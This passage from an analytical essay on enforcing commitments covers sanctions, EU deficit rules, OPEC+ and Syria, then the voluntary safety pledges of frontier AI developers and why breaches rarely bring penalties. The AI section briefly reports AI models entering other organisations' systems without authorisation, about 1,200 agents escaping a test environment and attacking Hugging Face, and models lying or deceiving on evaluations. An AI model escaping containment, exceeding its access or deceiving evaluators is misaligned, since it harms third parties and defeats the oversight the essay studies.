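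Miller argues that this record hides the success of the threat. Governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme, and those that would suffer most don't start one. The United States therefore punishes only governments that expected sanctions and decided to bear them. Suppose 20 governments want the bomb, the threat deters 15, and sanctions later stop one of the other five. Imposed sanctions then succeed only 20 percent of the time, but the policy as a whole has prevented or stopped 16 of the 20 programmes.

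The threat works only if it is credible and the target has much to lose. According to Miller, it became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that dealt in certain nuclear technologies. He measures how much a country had to lose by its dependence on the United States, including trade, economic and military aid, and American troops on its territory.

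He tested the argument using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own data on American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The design relies on the change in American policy in the late 1970s. Dependent countries might refrain from building nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as American protection, but the United States protected them before the change too. In the dissertation on which the article builds, Miller (2014) reports that dependent countries have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the sanctions policy began. He attributes most of the worldwide decline in new programmes to this deterrent effect.

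Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Neither country depended much on the United States. This pattern fits Miller's argument, but with so few programmes, a handful of different decisions would change it considerably.

South Korea and Taiwan were exceptions. They had started their programmes before the new laws and had not expected sanctions, so they learned something new from American pressure and gave way. Iraq, and for a time Iran, also backed down after international sanctions turned out heavier than they had probably anticipated. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann explains in Saunders and colleagues that a penalty can change behaviour after a breach if the violator underestimated its likelihood or size. Otherwise the violator has already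 taken the penalty into account.

Other policies changed at about the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Miller's statistical result holds whether or not he controls for treaty membership, but Fuhrmann suspects that comparing the years before and after 1976 may still pick up some of the treaty's effect. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, finds it difficult to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the supply restrictions. Those restrictions also applied to countries that did not depend on Washington, so they do not easily explain why dependence mattered more after 1976. They could explain it if dependent countries also relied most on Western nuclear technology.

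A third reviewer, Andrew Coe, adds that the Soviet Union restrained its allies as part of a tacit bargain with the United States, since both superpowers would have lost influence if each had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons. American threats may therefore have worked as well as they did partly because the Soviet Union didn't help the countries they targeted.

Studies of sanctions in general give another reason for caution. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested a bargaining model in which weak targets sometimes bluff by refusing a demand, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to make bluffing risky. The model predicts that imposed sanctions will succeed at most half the time, which matches their generally poor record. It also predicts that threats will succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sender little or when the sender cares a great deal about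 the issue. But Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for these predictions about threats or for the others they tested, and they concluded that senders and targets seemed to take little notice of each other.

Threats can succeed more often than imposed sanctions even without the reasoning the model assumes. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest treating sanctions more as law enforcement, to which firms and others adjust. The laws Miller studied fit that description fairly well, since Congress announced general penalties in advance instead of bargaining over each case. But enforcement was uneven. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help and gave less priority to stopping its nuclear programme.

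### When compliance brings no relief

Miller himself later warned that the threat was losing force. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he adds a third condition, which is that governments must believe they can avoid sanctions by holding back. He lists four cases that give them reason to doubt it:

- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place, and the United States invaded in 2003.
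- North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme, and the agreement collapsed.
- Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow its government.
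- Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement, according to the available evidence, when the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

The earlier calculation for false alarms shows how much damage this can do. With a gain of 10 and an even chance of punishment for a breach, the penalty has to be 10 if those who comply are never punished. If those who comply face a 40 percent chance of the same penalty, the penalty has to be 50. If they face a 50 percent chance, no penalty deters, because compliance gives no protection.

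Rewards, too, encourage compliance only when they depend on it. Miller's book argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, citing France and Pakistan. Coe objects that both governments expected the benefits whether or not they stopped their programmes.

Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, also observes that adversaries are learning to insulate their economies. He expects the United States to retain its influence over allies such as Japan and South Korea because they rely on it for protection. Influence over an adversary depends more on causing economic pain and credibly promising to end it. He noted that no country had joined the nuclear powers for more than 15 years, so his warning was that the threat of economic pain was weakening but had not yet failed.

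### France, Germany and the European deficit rules

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out penalties for eurozone countries whose government deficits persistently exceeded the limit of 3 percent of GDP. A country could have to deposit up to 0.5 percent of its GDP, and the deposit would become a fine if the country did not correct its deficit within two years. Germany had pushed hardest for these penalties, but by 2003 both Germany and France had exceeded the limit for two years in a row.

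In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving both countries to the last step before sanctions. The other governments' finance ministers had to approve this, but too few did. Instead, the ministers suspended the proceedings in return for a promise that both countries would get below 3 percent by 2005. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but it could not make the ministers vote for the next step. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

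Germany missed the new deadline, but an economic recovery helped bring both its deficit and France's below 3 percent by 2006. After that, Germany exceeded 3 percent only in a few years of crisis, and in 2009 it wrote a limit on borrowing into its constitution. France has exceeded 3 percent in most years since 2003. The two countries behaved differently after the same leniency, so domestic politics and growth probably mattered more than the decision not to punish.

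The other governments had reason to feel cheated, because Portugal, the first country to breach the limit, had raised taxes and used one-off measures to get back under it. By the end of 2005, five of the twelve eurozone countries were in proceedings for excessive deficits. This could reflect the spread of defection or weak growth, and Greece had been misreporting its deficits since before 2003. During the debt crisis that began in 2009, most EU members exceeded the limit, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of one lenient decision.

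In 2011 the governments made punishment more automatic. A fine that the Commission recommended would stand unless a large majority of governments voted against it, similar to the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The first serious test came in 2016, when the governments agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the governments accepted. That year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained a concession to France by saying "because it is France". Under the reform, a fine no longer needed the support of a majority of governments, but the Commission still had to recommend it.

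At the start of 2026, no EU country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit, although nine were in proceedings for one. The only fines under the rules were for misreported statistics, about €19 million for Spain in 2015 and €27 million for Austria in 2018. A reform in 2024 reduced the fines for excessive deficits to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months, in the hope that governments would be more willing to impose them. France had a deficit of 5.8 percent of GDP in 2024. A year of fines at the maximum rate would cost it 0.1 percent of GDP, about a twenty-eighth of what it borrowed above the EU's limit of 3 percent.

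The limit still influenced governments' budgets. The economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found fewer large deficits, but also fewer surpluses, than they would have expected without it. No government paid a fine for its deficit, so any such effect must have come from reputation, investors or the proceedings themselves. The pact shows that a threat is less credible when those who vote on it may need leniency later. It also gives some support to the Chayeses, though it cannot show what effect a fine would have had.

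### OPEC+ and the overproducers

OPEC+ may have been punishing overproduction when it raised output in 2025. Eight member countries raised their combined quota by 411,000 barrels a day in each of May, June and July, and by about 550,000 in both August and September. Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $75 a barrel at the beginning of April to about $60 in early May.

Kazakhstan's excess output of about 300,000 barrels a day in February 2025 was worth almost $20 million a day at $65 a barrel. A $10 fall in the price would nearly cancel that gain, costing Kazakhstan about $18 million a day if it sells everything it pumps. The same fall would cost Saudi Arabia about $60 million a day on exports of 6 million barrels, though its larger quota would make up for part of that.

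Kazakhstan's overproduction was smaller by November, mostly because quota increases had raised its limit by about 90,000 barrels a day. Its output had fallen by only about 40,000. Iraq's quota rose by about 6 percent over the same period, which made it easier to stay below its target. Raising quotas as a punishment therefore also permits part of the defection.

Several other explanations fit the increases at least as well. OPEC+ cited low oil stocks and a healthy market. Saudi Arabia had been losing market share to American and other producers, and in January President Trump had publicly asked it to lower prices. He announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, the day before the eight countries decided on the first large increase, so part of the fall in the oil price reflected fears for the world economy. If the increases had mainly been a punishment, the group would have had reason to stop them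 once the overproducers complied, or at least to offer to do so. It continued them through September even though Kazakhstan had barely changed its output.

OPEC had tried something similar 40 years earlier, with a clearer motive. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia cut its output by about three-quarters to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. In 1985 it abandoned this policy and more than doubled production, and by mid-1986 the price had fallen from almost $30 a barrel to around $10. The members agreed on new quotas that December, but by 1988 they were widely exceeding them again. The price war got members to negotiate again, which is compellence, but it deterred overproduction for two years at most.

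### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. The threat compelled Syria to hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014 without a US strike.

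It did not end the attacks. By April 2014 Syrian forces were dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria was allowed to keep but that the convention bans as a weapon. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks up to early 2019, almost all by the government and about 90 percent of them after Ghouta. Many killed few people or nobody. Counts based on witness accounts from a war zone are uncertain, but investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed enough cases to leave no doubt about the pattern.

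| Response | What Syria did next | Changes in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of strikes and disarmament deal, 2013 | Gave up most of its stockpile but used chlorine from 2014 and sarin again in 2017 | Government losing ground until Russia intervened in 2015 |
| US missile strike on one air base, April 2017 | Continued using chlorine, and killed 43 people in Douma a year later | Government besieging rebel areas near Damascus |
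| US, British and French strikes on three sites, April 2018 | Far fewer reported attacks and none as deadly | Government in control of most large cities |

The United States launched missiles at Syria in 2017 in response to a sarin attack that had killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun. It had not used force over chlorine attacks, and the next attacks that the OPCW attributed to the Syrian air force, at Saraqib and Douma in early 2018, both involved chlorine. Syria may have learned only that using sarin would provoke a strike. It may also have been short of sarin or preferred chlorine for driving people out of buildings, and there are too few cases to tell.

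The drop in chemical attacks after the 2018 strikes is the best sign of specific deterrence, but the course of the war could also explain it. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within about a day of the chemical attack there, and the government soon controlled the whole area around the capital. With fewer sieges left to win, it had less to gain from gas. The government was also rewarded for its aggression, because it kept Douma, and the strikes were a small penalty compared with control of a district beside the capital. When the United States concluded that Syria had used chlorine again in May 2019, it responded with economic sanctions rather than missiles.

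The evidence on other governments is no more encouraging. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in March 2018, eleven months after the first American strike on Syria. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, but nobody could credibly threaten Russia with missiles, so a strike on a weak violator is little evidence of how the same governments will treat a strong one.

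### Penalties and the decision to join

A penalty can also reduce an agreement's membership. Governments know that a financial crisis or an election may make them break an agreement they now intend to keep. Suppose joining is worth 8 to a government that sees a 50 percent chance of defaulting. Even if it would never cheat deliberately, it will refuse to join once the penalty for default exceeds 16.

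Climate agreements appear to fit this pattern. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was far from its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has no such penalty. But Paris also lets each country choose its own target, so countries may have joined because they could set easy targets rather than because there was no penalty for missing them.

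Hafner-Burton and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 95 American policymakers and other experts, including former members of Congress and trade officials, who had an average of 22 years of relevant experience. All read about the same trade agreement. Half read that an independent body would promptly take away some of the benefits from any country that broke the rules, and the other half read that there was no formal punishment. They said how likely they were to sign, then answered again after learning that the United States had a 50 percent chance of being unable to comply.

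The risk of default lowered their willingness to sign by about 15 percentage points. The drop was only 3 points larger in the group with enforcement, which is not statistically significant. If fear of the penalty were the reason, the difference should have been much larger. These respondents disliked making a promise that their country might break, whether or not anyone would formally punish it. The more patient respondents reacted more strongly, which suggests they were thinking of reputation or later retaliation.

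The result counts against a strong version of the trade-off, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. With such a small sample, the true difference could plausibly be 10 points larger than the one observed. Both groups also read that failing to comply could damage American credibility, so the formal penalty may have had little to add. The penalty only withdrew some of the agreement's benefits. Practitioners who tested the questions beforehand had dismissed automatic enforcement and additional fines as implausible, so the experiment doesn't show how governments would react to the heavier penalties that deep agreements might need. Earlier work by the same group found that enforcement makes people more willing to join at first, presumably because it also restrains the other members.

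### Exposing a breach that goes unpunished

Enforcement usually starts by making a breach public, which can backfire if no effective response follows. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer that discovers a violation and can either reveal or conceal it while a third country watches. If the third country would break or keep the rules regardless, concealment achieves nothing, so the enforcer reveals the breach. The choice is difficult when the third country will comply only as long as it believes the violator is complying too.

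Revealing the breach is the right choice if pressure will make the violator stop. If the violator will carry on regardless, the enforcer does better to say nothing, because a third country that learns its rival has broken the rules successfully will follow. Concealment works only while the third country is unsure what the violator wants. If it can work out that the violator has every reason to cheat, silence won't reassure it.

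In the model, the enforcer knows whether the violator will back down. Suppose instead that it has to guess, that it values each complying country at 6, and that it loses 1 by hiding the evidence. Revealing the breach yields 12 if the violator backs down and 0 if both countries end up breaking the rules. Concealing it successfully yields 5. Revealing it is therefore better only if the chance that the violator backs down is above about 42 percent.

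American policy towards Pakistan in the 1980s shows another motive for silence. Under a 1985 law, Pakistan could receive American aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear device. American intelligence agencies had growing evidence of the nuclear programme's progress, but presidents kept signing the certificates until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Acknowledging a device would have cut off aid automatically, which gave presidents a reason not to do so.

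Carnegie and Carson contrast a government that monitors the rules with an international body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, that cannot strategically withhold its findings. When the international body reports no violations, other members can be more confident that there are none, since it would have reported any it found. But it will also report violations that nobody is prepared to punish, and a country that was complying only because it thought its rival was complying will then have a reason to stop.

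## Enforcing commitments between AI developers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Watchdog groups and journalists regularly publish apparent breaches of these companies' safety promises, but penalties have rarely followed, which is the situation Carnegie and Carson warn about in their model. Unlike governments, these companies are subject to higher authorities that could punish a breach, but those authorities also prohibit some agreements between competitors.

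### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangers before release. According to the journalist Sanger (2026), the companies agreed to monitor themselves because federal rules could not keep up with new models. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says officials knew at the time that voluntary promises would not be enough, so President Biden issued an executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

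In May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a policy on how it would test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds that the company set for itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published none by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

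On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. The first step he proposed, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, was to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and training. He compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same day that "we will do the same", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). These were separate announcements rather than a contract, so neither company has an obvious legal claim if the other backs out.

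On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and, according to Sanger, said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other."

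The wording is weak even for a voluntary agreement. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and used "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, analysed the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

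On 3 December officials and the companies added deadlines. CNA (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same January date. The deadlines make a breach easier to establish, because a company without an auditor on 1 January has missed one. None had passed when the White House announced them, so the Accord had no record of compliance or breach yet.

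### The record so far

Much of the record on whether AI companies kept their earlier promises comes from one accuser, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to the companies' policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's findings.

The most disputed case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on severe risks. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous"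 and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods.

Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguard applies only after a test for long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to perform, so the safeguard may never apply. No independent body had the authority to decide who was right before the release, so the other parties were unlikely to agree that a breach had occurred, even though the facts were public.

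Google faced a similar accusation that month over an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this newer model.

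The clearest case is xAI, because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

There is no public sign that any of the three companies was penalized, and their rivals kept cooperating with them. In September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI then signed the Accord.

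Companies have also disclosed failures that nobody accuses them of choosing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. In the largest, in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training. Amodei responded by calling for industry-wide restraint rather than a penalty for OpenAI. Punishment can prevent such accidents only by making companies more careful, and it also gives companies a reason to hide accidents that do happen.

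OpenAI has also shown restraint without any visible threat from its rivals. Sanger reports that the company dropped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding high levels of deception. This is some evidence for the Chayeses' view that parties often comply for reasons other than punishment. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits or another public incident.

### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

Anthropic's best-known retreat was to remove a commitment, which is not a breach in the same sense. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities before the necessary safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment.

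Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding any could force a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

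Instead of breaking a commitment, a company can announce a weaker one and may then follow it perfectly. Rewriting a commitment is easier to detect than breaking it but harder to punish, because all twelve policies that METR examined provide for updates. If the penalty for breaking a commitment rises while rewriting it goes unpunished, companies have more reason to rewrite.

They also have more reason to promise little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for this purpose instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the new document much thinner and expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with it. This resembles the high compliance that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom associate with shallow treaties.

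Rewriting is also defensible, because a company that pauses while its rivals continue gets the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone. This is slightly too strong, since in December 2025 seven other companies' policies also had conditions for halting development. But each company decided for itself whether its conditions applied, so Anthropic could not count on any of them to stop.

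When a company revises its policy openly, the other parties at least know what to expect. A delay of, for example, six months before any weaker rule takes effect would preserve most of this benefit. The company could still change its policy, but not in time to release the model that created the pressure.

### Detection, penalties and time

Outsiders discovered most of these alleged breaches by comparing documents the companies had published, so a company can make detection harder by publishing less. Embedded evaluators could detect breaches sooner because they would see a model before its release. They could also help distinguish deliberate breaches from accidental ones, which would reduce the risk of punishing a company that tried to comply.

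The fines that two American states have set would do little to deter violations even if detection were certain. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

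The table shows how long Anthropic would need to earn each amount. Gallagher cites the lower revenue figure for early 2026, and Reuters, citing a source, reported the higher one for the end of July. Both are unaudited run rates, which scale up revenue from a short period to a full year.

| Maximum fine | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
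| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation in New York) | 26 minutes | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | 79 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 3 percent of a year's revenue at this rate (EU) | 11 days | 11 days |

Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company with $65 billion in annual revenue release a model two weeks earlier, and that this raises its revenue by 10 percent for those two weeks, a gain of $250 million. A single fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, could not deter this even if it were certain. Regulators may count several violations at once, but it would take 250 maximum fines to cancel the gain. An EU fine of 3 percent of annual revenue, or $1.95 billion, would deter it if the chance of paying was at least 13 percent. The actual EU fine would be smaller for a fast-growing company, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

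Much of the deterrent would therefore have to come from the others withholding cooperation later, and its strength depends on how long the companies expect to keep competing. Holland & Knight report Amodei's argument that companies have begun using AI to develop more capable AI, which shortens the time between generations of models. If a developer believes that the next generation or two will decide who leads the industry for good, it may attempt a breakout, and the later loss of its partners' cooperation will hardly deter it. A developer that expects decades of ordinary competition has much more to lose. Nobody knows which expectation is right, but a promise is least reliable when its parties expect the lead to be settled soon.

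### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This threat against defectors is credible because safeguards are expensive and a company gains by dropping them when its rivals have.

Dropping the same safeguard in response is nevertheless a poor punishment. Suppose a rival drops a safeguard, which brings it 10 in extra sales and exposes the public to an expected loss of 50. If OpenAI then drops the same safeguard and wins back 8 of the 10, the rival is still 2 ahead and has no reason to regret its decision, while the public's expected loss rises to 100.

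When AI developers punish each other by cutting safeguards, most of the damage falls on people outside the agreement. The railways of the 1880s, by contrast, punished each other by cutting rates, which benefited the farmers and merchants who paid for the transport. AI companies also cannot easily see how well a rival protects its models, so a mistaken accusation could set off a round of safeguard cuts that nobody wanted.

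OpenAI attached conditions to the clause, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the harm to the public, but they also limit how much the rival loses from the adjustment.

### A race in which promises are optional

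*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers would make and keep safety promises if others could punish violations. In its model, two developers race through about 100 steps. At each step, a developer that takes precautions loses 1 unit of payoff and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them avoids that loss and moves at speed 1.5. The two share a benefit of 4 per step in proportion to their speed, and the winner receives a prize of 10,000. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

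| Chance of disaster from skipping precautions | Best for the two developers together | What they do without promises or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip them | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Take them | Skip them |
| Above 78% | Take them | Take them |

The first boundary is at a third because two developers that skip precautions finish 1.5 times as fast, so they are better off unless they lose at least a third of their gains to disaster. Enforcement is necessary only in the case shown in the middle row.

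In the model, punishment slows the violator by 1, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, and slows the developer that punishes by either 0.3 or 1. If the rule binds everyone, punishment that slows the punisher by 0.3 also suppresses risk-taking in the top row, where risk-taking would have been beneficial. When punishing slows the punisher by 1, a lot of unsafe development remains in the middle row.

Voluntary promises work better in both rows. Developers that make no promise can take risks without punishment, and most do when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to promise, take precautions and punish anyone who promised but didn't take them. Some cheats survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as the violator. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes violators, and Han and colleagues regard sanctions as essential to the scheme.

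Developers in the model are free to stay out, but they join because those willing to commit skip precautions when a rival refuses. A developer that stays out then races against another risk-taker, which at moderate risk is worse for both. This is the same threat as in OpenAI's clause. It looks harmless in the model because only the developer that took the risk loses from a disaster. If the model also counted losses to the public, matching a rival's recklessness would be much less attractive, and skipping precautions would be the best outcome over a smaller range of risks.

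The prize is also 25 times as large as the benefits from all 100 steps combined. Punishment still works because it slows the violator before the race ends. A fine imposed after a developer has won would be much less effective. Restricting a violator's access to computing power is therefore closer to the model's penalty than the fines in SB 53 are.

*Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) shows that reputation can sometimes replace punishment. Members of a simulated population of 100 meet in pairs and can publicly promise to cooperate. Observers judge them only by what they do after both have promised, and members refuse to make promises with anyone they distrust. This keeps cooperation stable even though each observer sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection. But it works only if everyone knows who promised what and members can avoid harm by refusing to deal with a cheat. An AI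 developer that refuses to share research with an untrustworthy rival still has to compete with it.

### Larger fines and better detection

A voluntary agreement has to be worth joining as well as worth keeping. Suppose that complying costs a developer 20. Secretly breaking the rules saves that 20 and brings in another 35, but hiding it costs 10, so cheating is worth 45. Enforcers catch half of all cheats and wrongly fine 6 percent of compliant developers. Membership would be worth 80 if the agreement covered all frontier AI capacity, but it covers only 60 percent, so membership is worth 48.

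Cheating raises the chance of a fine from 6 to 50 percent, so the fine must exceed 102 to make cheating unprofitable. A developer that intends to comply gains 28 from membership before subtracting the expected loss from wrongful fines, so it joins only if the fine is below 467. The table shows how the results change when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption | Fine needed to deter cheating | Largest fine at which honest developers join |
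|---|---|---|
| As above | 102 | 467 |
| Enforcers catch 75% of cheats | 65 | 467 |
| Enforcers wrongly fine 20% of those that comply | 150 | 140 |
| Members cover 30% of frontier capacity | 102 | 67 |

Raising the fine deters cheating but makes joining less attractive, whereas better detection deters cheating without discouraging honest developers. In the last two rows, any fine large enough to deter cheating also drives away developers that would have complied.

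These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how rivals respond to each other. The experiment by Hafner-Burton and colleagues also found little evidence that a mild formal penalty deters policymakers from signing. The joining problem disappears where the law makes the rules compulsory, as SB 53 does for large developers, but it applies in full to the Accord, which a new company can decline to sign.

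### Who could punish a breach

Exposing a competitor's breach takes little effort and may win customers, so second-order free riding is less of a problem among rival companies than it is with sanctions between states. But a company with disputes of its own may prefer not to encourage scrutiny, like the finance ministers who judged each other's deficits.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that publishing the Accord gives the agency grounds to punish companies that don't live up to it. For a first deception, however, the FTC usually obtains an order to change the practice, and fines follow only if the company violates the order. The agency would also have to prove that a statement was false, which is much easier for a claim to have hired an auditor than for a belief about what companies should do.

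The Justice Department formed a task force on AI in November. On 3 December it announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance emphasises limits on automated systems, ongoing monitoring and independent testing. It creates no new offence, but it could give companies a reason to keep their controls working, since prosecutors consider compliance when deciding how to deal with misconduct.

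California and New York can enforce their own laws, but the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place.

Courts can impose much closer supervision once a company has lost a case. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to change how it runs its advertising technology business, after ruling that it held illegal monopolies. Under her order, a compliance monitor and a technical committee will oversee the changes for six years, and she counted private lawsuits against Google as a further incentive to comply, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The Accord has no comparable outside supervisor.

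It relies on auditors instead. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, and a second auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless competitors could undercut those who do the work properly. Both work for firms that sell audits and could profit from stricter rules, but the incentive they describe is real, because each company chooses its own auditor and a lenient one is cheaper and less likely to find anything. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's board. If the reports stay there, rivals cannot use them to learn who is complying.

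Customers could leave a company that breaks its promises, but few can judge its internal safeguards. The customers who sued over the September announcements complained about too much restraint, because they feared that slower development would make their subscriptions less valuable.

Suppliers of chips and computing power could hurt a violator most, because they could slow it down immediately. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, signed the Accord. But it would lose sales by cutting off a large customer, and other suppliers might take its place. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that investors and computing providers instead push against such commitments, because funders of billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

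The federal government has stronger tools than fines, such as export controls, which the Cato Institute says effectively banned some of Anthropic's models from the market. Cato objects that the Accord doesn't limit when officials may use such tools. As with the nonproliferation sanctions Miller describes, the threat deters less if companies that keep their promises may be punished anyway.

### The antitrust obstacle

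To enforce an agreement to slow down, developers would need common limits, a way to monitor each other and a joint response to cheating. The same features allow a cartel to survive. American antitrust law tries to prevent competitors from creating them, and it makes no general exception for good motives.

The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without examining its effects. For other forms of cooperation, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow the development of more capable models could fall into the first category. Joint safety research is much easier to defend if each company sets its own timetable.

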